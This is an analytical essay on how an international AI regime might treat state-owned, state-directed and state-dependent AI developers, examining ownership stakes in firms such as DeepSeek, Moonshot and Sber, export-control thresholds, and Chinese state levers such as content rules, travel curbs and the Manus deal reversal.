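# State-owned and state-directed AI developers in an international AI regime

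## What it means to regulate a firm or a state

An international AI regime would be a set of rules, agreed between governments, on how organisations may build the most capable AI systems, with a body to check that organisations comply. No regime with inspection powers exists yet. Researchers have proposed several, and they must decide early on whether the new body would deal with the companies that train advanced models or with the states where those companies are based.

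The choice between regulating firms and regulating states assumes that the two are separate. For many developers (organisations that train advanced AI models, whether companies, state enterprises, public laboratories or ministries), that is only partly true. Some belong to a government, some take instructions from one, and some depend heavily on its contracts. According to the convergence argument, the choice makes no difference for these developers, because rules for a laboratory that the government controls are already rules for the government. Whether this argument is correct depends on what a regime would require, and of whom.

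### Limits, reports and inspections

Most proposals would have the new body do some mix of setting limits, receiving reports and carrying out inspections. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) divides the work into setting standards and monitoring compliance, and mentions inspections of large data centres as a more intrusive possibility. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

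In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes extra scrutiny for any developer that wants to train a model with more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a computing threshold he expects regulators to raise over time. The developer would tell its government before training starts, describe how it guards the model against theft, and hand over the results of its safety tests. The largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors, who could later visit to look for tampered chips and check the reports' accuracy.

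All of this would happen within one country, between a company and its government. Belfield's international agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, and a state without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would therefore regulate states that regulate firms, though Belfield points out that the firms are few, perhaps five to ten of the largest companies in the world.

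Checking compliance is the hard part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines "verification" as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. It covers three tasks: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not running a forbidden training run, and checking that the model under test is the model in use. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras.

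Scher and Thiergart mainly ask how the governments of the United States and China could check on each other, and they assume that states will be deeply involved in the big AI projects. They add that a government could use many of the same methods to check its own companies. Inspectors can count chips the same way whoever owns them, but their job is harder when a state is doing the hiding. A company that conceals a training run has to fool an authority with police powers on its own soil, whereas a state that conceals one from foreigners can use those powers to help the developer. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres, since a determined state could spread one large run across several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips each.

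### Who is bound, who is visited, who answers

An international AI regime assigns three roles that people tend to conflate when they talk about "regulating firms" or "regulating states". The *addressee* is the party that a treaty or rule legally binds. The *inspected party* is the one whose buildings, records and staff the inspectors examine. The party that *answers for a breach* has to explain itself, put the matter right and bear any penalty. Although a driver holds all three roles under a speed limit, different parties usually hold them in international arrangements.

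International rules are nearly always addressed to states, because international organisations are created by agreements between states. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines an international organisation as a formal entity that rests on an agreement under international law, has at least three members (sometimes two), typically states, and has at least one organ with a will distinct from that of its members. Companies do not normally join such organisations, but inspectors can still visit their sites.

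Canada's nuclear industry shows how a state's international obligations can reach a firm. Under a safeguards agreement in force since 1972, Canada has to report its nuclear material to the IAEA and accept inspections. The national regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), passes these duties on to companies through their licences. The CNSC's *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy* requires licensees to let IAEA inspectors in so that they can verify "Canada's declarations". One licensee is Cameco, which converts uranium for reactor fuel at Port Hope, Ontario. Cameco's *Renewal of Operating Licence FFOL-3631.0/2027 for the Port Hope Conversion Facility* (2026) counts 66 safeguards inspections and verification activities there between 2017 and 2025, a total that combines the work of the IAEA, the CNSC and Cameco itself. Although the inspections take place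 at Cameco's plant, the obligation to the IAEA is Canada's. If uranium went missing, Cameco would be accountable to Canada, which would in turn be accountable to the IAEA.

A federal Crown corporation, a company owned by the Canadian government, ran the plant from 1944 until Cameco took over in 1988. Cameco's shares now trade in Toronto and New York, according to Mining Weekly's *Cameco's Port Hope facility secures 10yr operating licence*. So for its first sixteen years, the safeguards agreement bound Canada and covered a plant that Canada owned. The agreement still bound Canada when the plant changed owners. The legal text cannot settle whether inspectors learn as much from a state company as from a private one.

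Other industries divide the roles differently, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) compares several. In forestry, certification bodies audit firms and their projects directly. In aviation, a United Nations agency audits each state's oversight of its airlines. If the US regulator finds that a country falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The state is bound by the rules and audited, but the penalty falls on its airlines.

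Trager and colleagues choose the aviation model for AI. Their International AI Organization would certify state jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects", and participating states would refuse imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. National regulators would oversee the firms, largely because international staff who examined the most advanced ones might carry technical secrets elsewhere. If a state lacked a capable regulator, the organisation could monitor its firms at the state's request, but the international obligations would still fall on the state.

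This design works best where there is a civilian industry for the state to oversee. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except systems that developers build under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, leaves state-built military and intelligence systems to some separate arrangement. By that definition, a state enterprise's commercial chatbot is civilian because its purpose is not sensitive. A private laboratory that adapts a model for an army is harder to classify, because a contract is not obviously "direct authority".

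National laws draw a similar line. Many contain a national-security exemption, which excludes military or security activity from a rule's scope. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives the European Union's AI Act as the clearest example and finds comparable exemptions across its sample. The rules for exempt activity are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. If a developer has both civilian and military or security customers, its obligations on a given project may depend largely on whether the exemption covers that project.

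### Owned, directed, dependent

"State-controlled" is too blunt a word for the ties between governments and developers. It covers at least three different relationships.

A *state-owned developer* is one in which public bodies hold, directly or through funds, enough equity or votes to decide its policy. China Telecom, a central state enterprise whose research arm trains the TeleChat models, is an example. A *state-directed developer* does not belong to the state, but the state can instruct it through law, party bodies, licences or orders. The best-known example is probably DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a private hedge fund. Chinese authorities can give it instructions regardless of who owns its shares. A *state-dependent developer* can refuse the state, but doing so seriously harms its business because it needs the state's contracts, clearances, chips or power. Anthropic,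 the US company behind the Claude models, is an example. When it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use in 2026, the government moved to cut it out of defence work.

One way to distinguish state-owned, state-directed and state-dependent developers is by what happens when they refuse the state. If the state owns the developer, it can replace the managers. A state-directed developer that refuses has broken a rule or defied an order, and the authorities can punish it. A state-dependent developer that refuses has done nothing unlawful, but it loses a customer or a supply of chips and has to work out whether it can manage without them.

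A state can own a developer, direct it from inside and control the licences it needs, each to a different degree. China Telecom, for example, is state-owned, has an internal party committee and needs state licences to run its networks. Ownership is not always the strongest of these ties. A public fund may hold a majority of the shares and leave the managers alone, while a ministry with no shares uses a licence to decide what the company may release.

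Regulation can itself tie developers to states. In Belfield's scheme, a developer that rejects oversight could not gather the chips for a large training run, so every private developer would be state-dependent to that extent. He also explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs together. It would be hard to separate the companies from the states in such a project.

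### The convergence argument

With these terms in place, the argument for a developer under state control runs like this:

1. The state can get its way with the developer.
2. What the developer does is therefore, in fact or in law, what the state does.
3. To inspect or hear from the developer is therefore to inspect or hear from the state.

Conclusion: for such a developer, the choice between regulating firms and regulating states makes no difference.

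The argument moves from power to conduct to knowledge, and each step is a substantive inference. It also has to hold for all three roles: the party that signs, the party that answers for a breach, and the party that is inspected. If the developer's acts are the state's acts, the same party answers for a breach whichever of them signed. If a visit to the developer is also a visit to the state, it doesn't matter which is the inspected party. The choice of addressee would then be a formality. But "no difference" is a strong claim, because a national-security exemption could shelter a ministry and not a company even if all three premises were true.

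If a state and its AI laboratories are effectively one party, negotiators can bind whichever is easier to bind, and a pledge from a laboratory's director is worth as much as one from its government. But a regime that certifies national oversight would have a problem, because the regulator and the laboratory would have the same owner. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's inspections with those of an elevator company and said that a notice that the owner of the house had inspected the elevator might not be as credible. If the state and its laboratories are in practice separate, a treaty could bind a state that has little idea what its laboratories are doing.

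The clearest evidence that a state cannot get its way with a developer would be the developer's persistent refusal of a demand the government cared about. Harsh enough consequences can make refusal rare without making it impossible, so the number of state-dependent developers the argument covers depends on how harsh the consequences must be before the state counts as able to get its way. A state may also fail to get its way because ministries want different things from the same laboratory, or because officials know too little about the work to give a useful order or to notice that the staff have ignored it.

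A government may be able to stop any training run in the country and still have no part in most of them, so its power to intervene does not establish that it was involved. Belfield notes that until recently governments learned of new frontier models only when a company announced them or chose to give advance notice. Nor does the power to control a company make the company's act the state's in law if the legal test for attribution requires more, such as an actual instruction. The factual and legal answers can differ, because a state may be behind an act for which the law does not hold it responsible, and it may be legally responsible for the act of an official who ignored his orders.

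For inspection, a state and its developer cannot be treated as one party if the developer knows things the state does not, or would disclose things the state would withhold. Nuclear practice already allows for this. In Canada, CNSC rules let IAEA inspectors check source data that a licensee has never sent to the regulator. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well as checks on AI agreements, but neither would add much if a developer's staff could only repeat the official account. A state is also larger than any one of its developers, so inspectors could find everything in order at a state company's data centre and still know nothing about a military laboratory in the next province.

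## State ownership of AI developers

A government can own part of a company without having the power to dismiss its managers, and the percentage reported in headlines rarely shows which rights the government acquired. This matters for the convergence argument because ownership is the most obvious reason to believe its first premise, that the state can make the developer do what it wants.

### What a shareholding gives a state

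A share normally carries several rights, which founders and investors can separate by contract. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the profits and, if the company is sold, part of the price. Votes let shareholders elect directors and approve major changes such as a merger. A board seat gives the holder's representative a say in the company's plans and access to papers that ordinary shareholders seldom see. A veto lets the holder block particular decisions even when everyone else is in favour.

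A government with only cash-flow rights earns money when the developer does well. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, warns in The Wire China that a government with a stake in an AI laboratory may hesitate to act against it on safety or other grounds. But to order the laboratory to stop a training run as a shareholder, the government would need votes, board seats or a veto, which cash-flow rights do not include.

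A shareholder's share of the votes can differ greatly from their share of the equity. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with a class of shares that gives its founder, Yan Junjie, extra votes. According to *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, which sells Chinese ownership data, Yan had 72.1% of the votes at listing. His holding vehicles had 22.7% of the shares after a further share sale in July.

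Governments can get a similar effect with a *golden share*, a small stake that carries special rights such as a veto or a board seat. Power, in *1% ownership stake. 100% veto power. Sayari exposes the CCP’s invisible control*, describes stakes of about 1% in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent that let state-affiliated bodies approve senior staff and block strategic transactions. Power, who writes for another ownership-data company, concludes that the Communist Party controls these platforms. The rights he lists support the narrower conclusion that officials can stop a product. To have the company build a particular model, they need the managers' agreement or some power that does not come from the share. A veto might be enough for an AI treaty that mainly forbids things.

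### Tracing a stake through funds

Governments often invest through funds that invest through other funds, so a company's own share register may not name them. *Look-through ownership* is a holder's share of a company after multiplying the stakes along each chain of funds and adding the chains:

look-through share = Σ over all chains (stake₁ × stake₂ × … × stakeₙ)

Suppose a city owns 60% of a fund that holds 10% of a laboratory, and 30% of a second fund that holds 20% of the same laboratory. The city holds 6% through each fund, so its look-through share is 12%, although it does not appear in the laboratory's register.

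In July 2026, the Chinese luggage maker Anhui Korrun told its stock exchange that it had a look-through holding of 0.0114% in DeepSeek, AsiaOne reported. A Korrun subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a 2.9 billion yuan fund, giving it about 1.38% of the fund, and the fund had bought an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two percentages gives Korrun's holding. The filing was also rare public evidence of DeepSeek's price, because paying 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company.

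The formula measures financial interest well but is a poor measure of control. If a ministry owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a developer, the ministry's look-through share is only 13.3%, but the chain of majorities lets it choose the directors of all three companies. A ministry may also have a large look-through share and no vote, as when it supplies 90% of a fund's capital as a limited partner, an investor who leaves decisions to the fund's manager.

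### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, originally funded the laboratory through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In March 2025 he was still turning investors away. He was wary of those with links to the state because he thought ties to Beijing would make it harder for his models to spread abroad, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *DeepSeek може випустити нову ШІ-модель у квітні, засновник не хоче продавати акції*. Fifteen months later he accepted state money on unusual terms.

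The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) describes DeepSeek's first funding round, which raised just over 50 billion yuan in June 2026. Outside investors had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages, got no votes, and could not sell for five years. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, which invested in DeepSeek directly and kept its votes. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify the terms.

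The state fund contributed a small amount, roughly 1 billion yuan according to the newsletter CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026). That figure is consistent with the 0.28% stake that WireScreen found, which would have cost about 980 million yuan at the price in Korrun's filing. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, quotes a source who valued the company at 400 billion yuan. At that valuation, 1 billion yuan would have bought 0.25%.

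State-backed investors supplied 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round in October, up from 2% in the first, according to figures that The Information obtained for *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* and World Journal relayed in *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile and CITIC Securities put in 8 billion yuan each, and China Telecom and China Life also took part. The whole round bought only about a sixth of DeepSeek, so the state-backed investors' stake in the company is far smaller than 27%.

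| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company afterwards | about 351 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| State investors' money | about 1 billion yuan | about 28.5 billion yuan |
| Share of DeepSeek this bought | about 0.3% | about 4.6% |

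Company registry data lead to a similar estimate. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the partnership for second-round investors holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. State investors' 27% share of that holding equals 4.7% of the company. The second round also diluted the national fund's original stake to about 0.23%, so state investors hold a little under 5% in total.

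That total could be somewhat too low, because some of the private funds in the round may have state money behind them. It could also be somewhat too high, because it counts each state-backed investor's entire stake as the state's. For example, China Mobile's contribution is equivalent to about 1.3% of DeepSeek, but a strict look-through calculation would include only the portion that belongs to China Mobile's state owner.

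Liang Wenfeng has kept control of DeepSeek even as his stake has fallen. ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), based on the registry, puts his direct and indirect stake at about 67.4% after the second round, down from roughly 84% before any outsider invested. China Mobile and Tencent have a claim on the profits through the second-round partnership, but Liang decides how the partnership votes its 17.3% because he owns 99% of the firm that runs it.

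If votes follow registered shares, the national fund can't pass or block a shareholder resolution at DeepSeek. It has well under 1% of the votes, while Liang has far more than the two-thirds that Chinese company law requires for changing a company's articles. CIW's argument that any company doing business with DeepSeek now has two counterparties, Liang and Beijing, is therefore an exaggeration where shareholder votes are concerned. A veto in a private agreement would change that, but the reported terms mention only votes. DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing in Shanghai may settle the matter, since a prospectus would have to describe such rights.

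Zhang offers a better reason to take the small stake seriously. The national fund's starting capital came from the third phase of China's semiconductor fund, and she argues that the national fund invests to align DeepSeek's products with the country's chip industry. Chinese chipmakers gain if a popular model runs best on their hardware. But DeepSeek had adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips by April, two months before the fund invested, so the fund's shares did not lead it to do so.

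State investors don't seem to have received much information for their money either. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that second-round investors had almost no room to negotiate and received limited data, and that some state investors stayed out because they would not invest through the partnership. This matters for the last step of the convergence argument, from hearing the developer to hearing the state, because state enterprises can own stakes worth billions of yuan in a laboratory and still know little about its work.

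### Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has more state capital, but it is much harder to see. None of the thirteen direct shareholders in its Chinese operating company is a government body. WireScreen traced each one to its ultimate owners and found eighteen government bodies that together hold 18.1%. The national pension fund has 7.4%, the Shenzhen finance bureau 2.7%, the central agency that supervises state enterprises 1.3%, and the city of Yangzhou about 1%. Most of the others hold a fraction of a percent.

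The register confirms only the first link in each ownership chain. The 18.1% figure does not appear in any filing. WireScreen calculated it from many filings, and the result depends on which holdings it counted. It left out the 1.8% held by state-linked insurers, and it reported the holdings of state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance funds (3.6%) separately, without adding them to the total. The figure is also not a share of the whole Moonshot group. Foreign investors usually hold their shares in a parent company abroad, which files nothing in China. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%, and the company has confirmed none of them.

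Ownership alone doesn't give the state control of Moonshot. Even if the 18.1% figure is exactly right, it combines the stakes of holders who may want different things. A pension fund presumably wants returns, whereas a city government may want jobs and tax revenue. The central government could try to make all eighteen holders act together, but they would have to work through the managers of the funds between them and the company. They would then face Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who holds 51.8% of the operating company.

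The state's holding in Zhipu, a Beijing developer that also trades as Z.ai, is easier to check because the company published it when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. WireScreen, citing the prospectus, reports that government bodies hold 4.9% and that Tsinghua University, the public university where Zhipu began, holds another 3.5%. Eight shareholders who have agreed to vote together control 30.2%.

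Some of Zhipu's state investors had local aims. When funds linked to the city of Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025, the company said it would use the money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding province. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, relaying a Reuters report, presents the deal as part of Hangzhou's effort to become an AI centre. A city government that invests for this reason may care more about where a developer opens offices than about which models it trains.

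The size of the state's stake is also a poor guide to how foreign governments treat a company. Of the five leading Chinese start-ups in WireScreen's study, only Zhipu was on a US restriction list in February 2025, although Moonshot had roughly twice as much traced state capital.

### Developers that states own

Other developers are clearly state-owned. Humain, which builds data centres and language models in Saudi Arabia, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company (Chavez 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). The state has the profits, the votes and the chairmanship, and Humain's managers are very unlikely to refuse an instruction from the crown prince.

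Russia's finance ministry holds 50% plus one share of Sber, the bank behind the GigaChat models, and private investors hold nearly all the rest. This bare majority lets the state elect most of the board, so Sber is a state-owned developer even though about half of its dividends go to other shareholders.

Like China Telecom, China Mobile is a state enterprise with its own models, the Jiutian family. Both companies also invested in DeepSeek. Beijing can change what China Mobile trains by replacing the company's head, but China Mobile's 8 billion yuan investment gives it no vote on what DeepSeek trains.

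Some public developers have no shares, so the look-through formula cannot be applied to them. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, is part of a government research council. In China, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are public research bodies. The state controls these laboratories through its power to appoint the director and set the budget, so a treaty that defined state ownership by equity alone would leave them out.

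G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is harder to classify. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the US investment firm Silver Lake. Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. G42 does not publish a full breakdown of its shareholdings. Chavez describes it as "effectively UAE-controlled", which could be true even if the state does not own a majority of the shares. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser, which is probably better evidence of the company's relationship with the state than a full breakdown would be.

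A state can own a developer without controlling everything the developer uses. Under the plans Chavez describes, Amazon would run the cloud systems in one of Humain's two main projects while Humain built the language models. In the other, Humain would run the data centres itself but would need US export licences for the Nvidia chips. Microsoft operates its own cloud inside G42's data centres, under security assurances the companies have agreed on. So even if the Saudi or Emirati state can dictate what its developer attempts, a US company may hold the usage records and the US government may decide how many chips the developer gets.

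### Where existing rules draw the line

A treaty could set an ownership threshold instead of judging each developer separately. Export controls provide a model. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods and technology. For years, exporters could treat an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company as unrestricted. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, changed that on 29 September 2025.

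BIS's 50% rule extends restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which total 50%. The rule applies only to companies with listed owners, whether or not those owners belong to a state, so it would not cover a laboratory owned entirely by an unlisted ministry.

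The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office responsible for the rule, explains that a company restricted because of its owners counts as a restricted owner in turn. The rule therefore does not use the look-through formula. If a listed company holds 50% of company A, and A holds 50% of company B, the rule covers B, although the listed company's look-through share of B is only 25%. If the listed company instead held 49% of A, and A held all of B, the rule would cover neither A nor B, although the listed company's look-through share of B would be 49%. This method follows majority control down a chain better than multiplication does, but a difference of one percentage point at the top can decide whether the rule covers the companies below.

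The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension in November 2026 but has not repealed the rule, which could return after 10 January 2027.

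An ownership threshold can catch the wrong company. If Entity List companies had supplied half the capital of DeepSeek's second-round partnership, the rule would treat the partnership as their affiliate, even though they would have no vote in it because Liang's firm makes its decisions. The threshold can also miss a developer that an Entity List company controls. With special shares like Yan's in MiniMax, an Entity List company could control a developer while holding 22.7% of the equity, far below the 50% threshold.

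The rule can also fail to cover a wholly owned subsidiary. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. But the Affiliates Rule does not draw on that list, so a parent's listing would not bring even a wholly owned subsidiary under the rule.

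US laboratories have set their own, differing limits on Chinese-owned customers. The Atlantic Council reports that Google serves Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid customers from training rival models on its outputs, while OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Anthropic has gone further, and since September 2025 its terms have excluded organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other unsupported countries.

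A Singapore start-up could breach Anthropic's ownership limit because passive Chinese investors supplied 60% of its capital, even if its Singaporean founders held all the voting rights. The limit also cannot stop a customer who hides its identity from the seller, even if that customer's ownership is clear. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to extract nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude.

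A treaty that used a threshold to identify state-owned developers would have the same problem. At 10% look-through ownership, it would catch Moonshot, where eighteen public bodies hold stakes through funds and the founder has a majority, but miss DeepSeek, where the state has a direct vote. A 50% threshold would exclude both and include Sber. Russia could then take Sber below the threshold by selling two shares, though Sber's managers would still have little reason to defy the finance ministry.

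The size of a state's stake does not show whether it controls a developer, so no ownership threshold can settle the question. WireScreen suggests asking who holds the economic interest, who holds the vote, which legal entity the stake is in, and who is behind the registered shareholder. A treaty body could get most of the answers by requiring developers to hand over their voting agreements and partnership contracts, which company registries usually do not show. On that evidence, the state could use its ownership to direct Humain, Sber and the public laboratories, and probably G42. It would need some power other than its shares to direct DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

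## State direction of private AI firms in China

Chinese officials can undo a private AI company's sale to a foreign buyer, keep its founders in the country and set rules for its chatbot's answers, even if the state owns no shares in it. These powers belong to different bodies, from the national internet regulator to city governments, and each affects a different part of the business. It is less clear whether officials also decide what such companies build.

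### Party committees and the duty to assist

The Communist Party is present inside companies through party committees, each headed by a secretary. He Jianfeng is both party secretary and chairman of Shenzhen Investment Holdings, a state company. He also sits on the board of Ping An, an insurer that the government has named a national champion in AI and in which the state holds only a minority stake. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, note that he is on the board committee that advises on Ping An's strategy and major investments. Ping An reported that it adopted all of the committee members' suggestions in 2024.

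Outsiders know this much because Ping An is a listed company and publishes annual reports. Unlisted laboratories such as DeepSeek publish nothing comparable, so outsiders mostly have to guess what part the party plays in their decisions.

Founders also have personal ties to the party and state. Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and Liu Qiangdong of JD.com have all held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. Cheng and Lim cite a study which found that only five founders or controllers of China's top hundred private companies had no formal ties to the party-state. Founders can use these seats to lobby the state as well as receive instructions from it. Li used his to push for rules that would help Baidu's driverless taxis operate commercially.

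Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law raises a different worry because it contains a duty to assist the intelligence services. How much it can compel companies to do is disputed. The convergence argument depends largely on whether companies must only hand over information they already hold or must also build new things for the intelligence services. The duty would let officials direct a laboratory's research only if it included building new things. Known cases are unlikely to settle the question, since neither the companies nor the government has much reason to publicise a request.

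### Registration and content rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, supervises what AI products show the public. Its March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms set up a compulsory register of algorithms and required platforms to promote "positive energy" and socialist values. Its January 2023 rules on synthetic media required labels for AI-generated content and real-name registration for deepfake services.

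According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, many of these provisions were too vague to enforce. The register mattered more because CAC staff learned from it what information to ask AI companies for and which interventions were technically feasible. The CAC later adapted the register for generative AI.

Companies also pushed back on the generative AI rules. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final version, issued in July, included many of the suggested changes, but compliance remained a heavy burden.

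Timing probably helped the companies. ChatGPT had just shown China's leaders that Chinese developers were behind, and the economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022. Carnegie sees a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. If so, companies may find it harder to repeat Baidu's 2023 success now that Chinese models are close to the best.

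The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services let the CAC regulate what a company offers to users, but on their face they have little bearing on a model that a laboratory trains and keeps to itself. A treaty that limited training runs would require the state to know about those models too.

### Computing power and government contracts

Local governments steer developers mainly with money. One method is the computing voucher, which covers some or all of the cost of renting processing power for work in fields the central leadership favours. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) reports that Shenzhen gave out nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers to more than 40 companies in March 2025. Shanghai followed with a 6 billion yuan programme that covers up to 100% of a qualifying company's computing rental costs.

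Nye and Sun's own figures suggest that the party-state does not monopolise critical computing resources for the biggest developers, although they conclude that it does. Shenzhen's vouchers averaged less than 5 million yuan per company, and Shanghai's whole programme is about a twentieth of what Alibaba spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought roughly 10,000 advanced chips with its own money before the United States restricted their export. A laboratory that can raise 100 billion yuan from investors does not depend on vouchers, though a small robotics start-up may well do so.

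The state's hold on private AI firms could strengthen if chips ran short. The industry ministry is linking data centres into a national network, and a large programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute routes work through state-directed facilities. Officials who decide whose computing jobs run first on such a network would have power over companies without enough chips of their own.

Government contracts give officials a more direct say, because a customer can specify what it wants made. Cheng and Lim examined two published contracts to see what the companies got besides money. Yitu, a facial-recognition company, supplied a system to railway police in Nanjing. It had to hand over the source code and development tools it made for the job, keep no copies, and return or delete all the data. Huawei, which runs a government cloud for Sichuan province, must pay 30% of the contract's value if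 it breaks its confidentiality duties or fails to return and destroy the data. It faces investigation by the state security agencies for especially serious breaches.

Officials who write such terms evidently think a supplier might misuse what it learns. They seem to regard Yitu and Huawei as outside businesses with their own interests, at least where data is concerned. But two contracts are a small sample, and Cheng and Lim accept that the most sensitive deals may be confidential and that informal data-sharing could exist.

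### Permission to travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. The report, which also ran in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relied on unnamed sources. State enterprises have long held the passports of senior executives, but extending such limits to private companies is unusual. Officials reportedly decide whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

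By September, China's travel limits also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes separate rules, which took effect on 15 September, that allow exit bans on people officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

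Travel limits give officials personal leverage over the people who run a laboratory, which a shareholding does not. A founder who might accept a fine on the company could reconsider if he and his family needed the government's permission to leave the country. The stated purpose is only to stop knowledge from leaking abroad. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are restricted. The limits may also backfire, because they give engineers who want an international career a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

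### The Manus decision

The clearest use of state power over a private AI developer so far concerns Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research for users. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and in December it announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth more than $2 billion.

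On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The NDRC gave no reasons in its announcement, which Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) relays in one sentence.

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, an analysis from the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer, reconstructs how Chinese law could reach the deal:

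1. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly".
2. Much of Manus's early development took place in China, which gave officials a territorial link.
3. The NDRC treated the target as the Manus "project", a continuous piece of technology and teamwork, and not merely as shares in a Singapore company.
4. Meta's purchase therefore counted as an indirect foreign investment in a Chinese project.

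The parties could not appeal, because the law makes security review decisions final.

The review rules also define control more broadly than the US 50% rule does. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a foreign buyer has control if it holds a majority of the shares, has enough votes to sway the board, or can otherwise materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. This test would also cover control through special voting shares. However, a company cannot easily work out in advance how much influence, or how much connection to China, is enough for the rules to apply.

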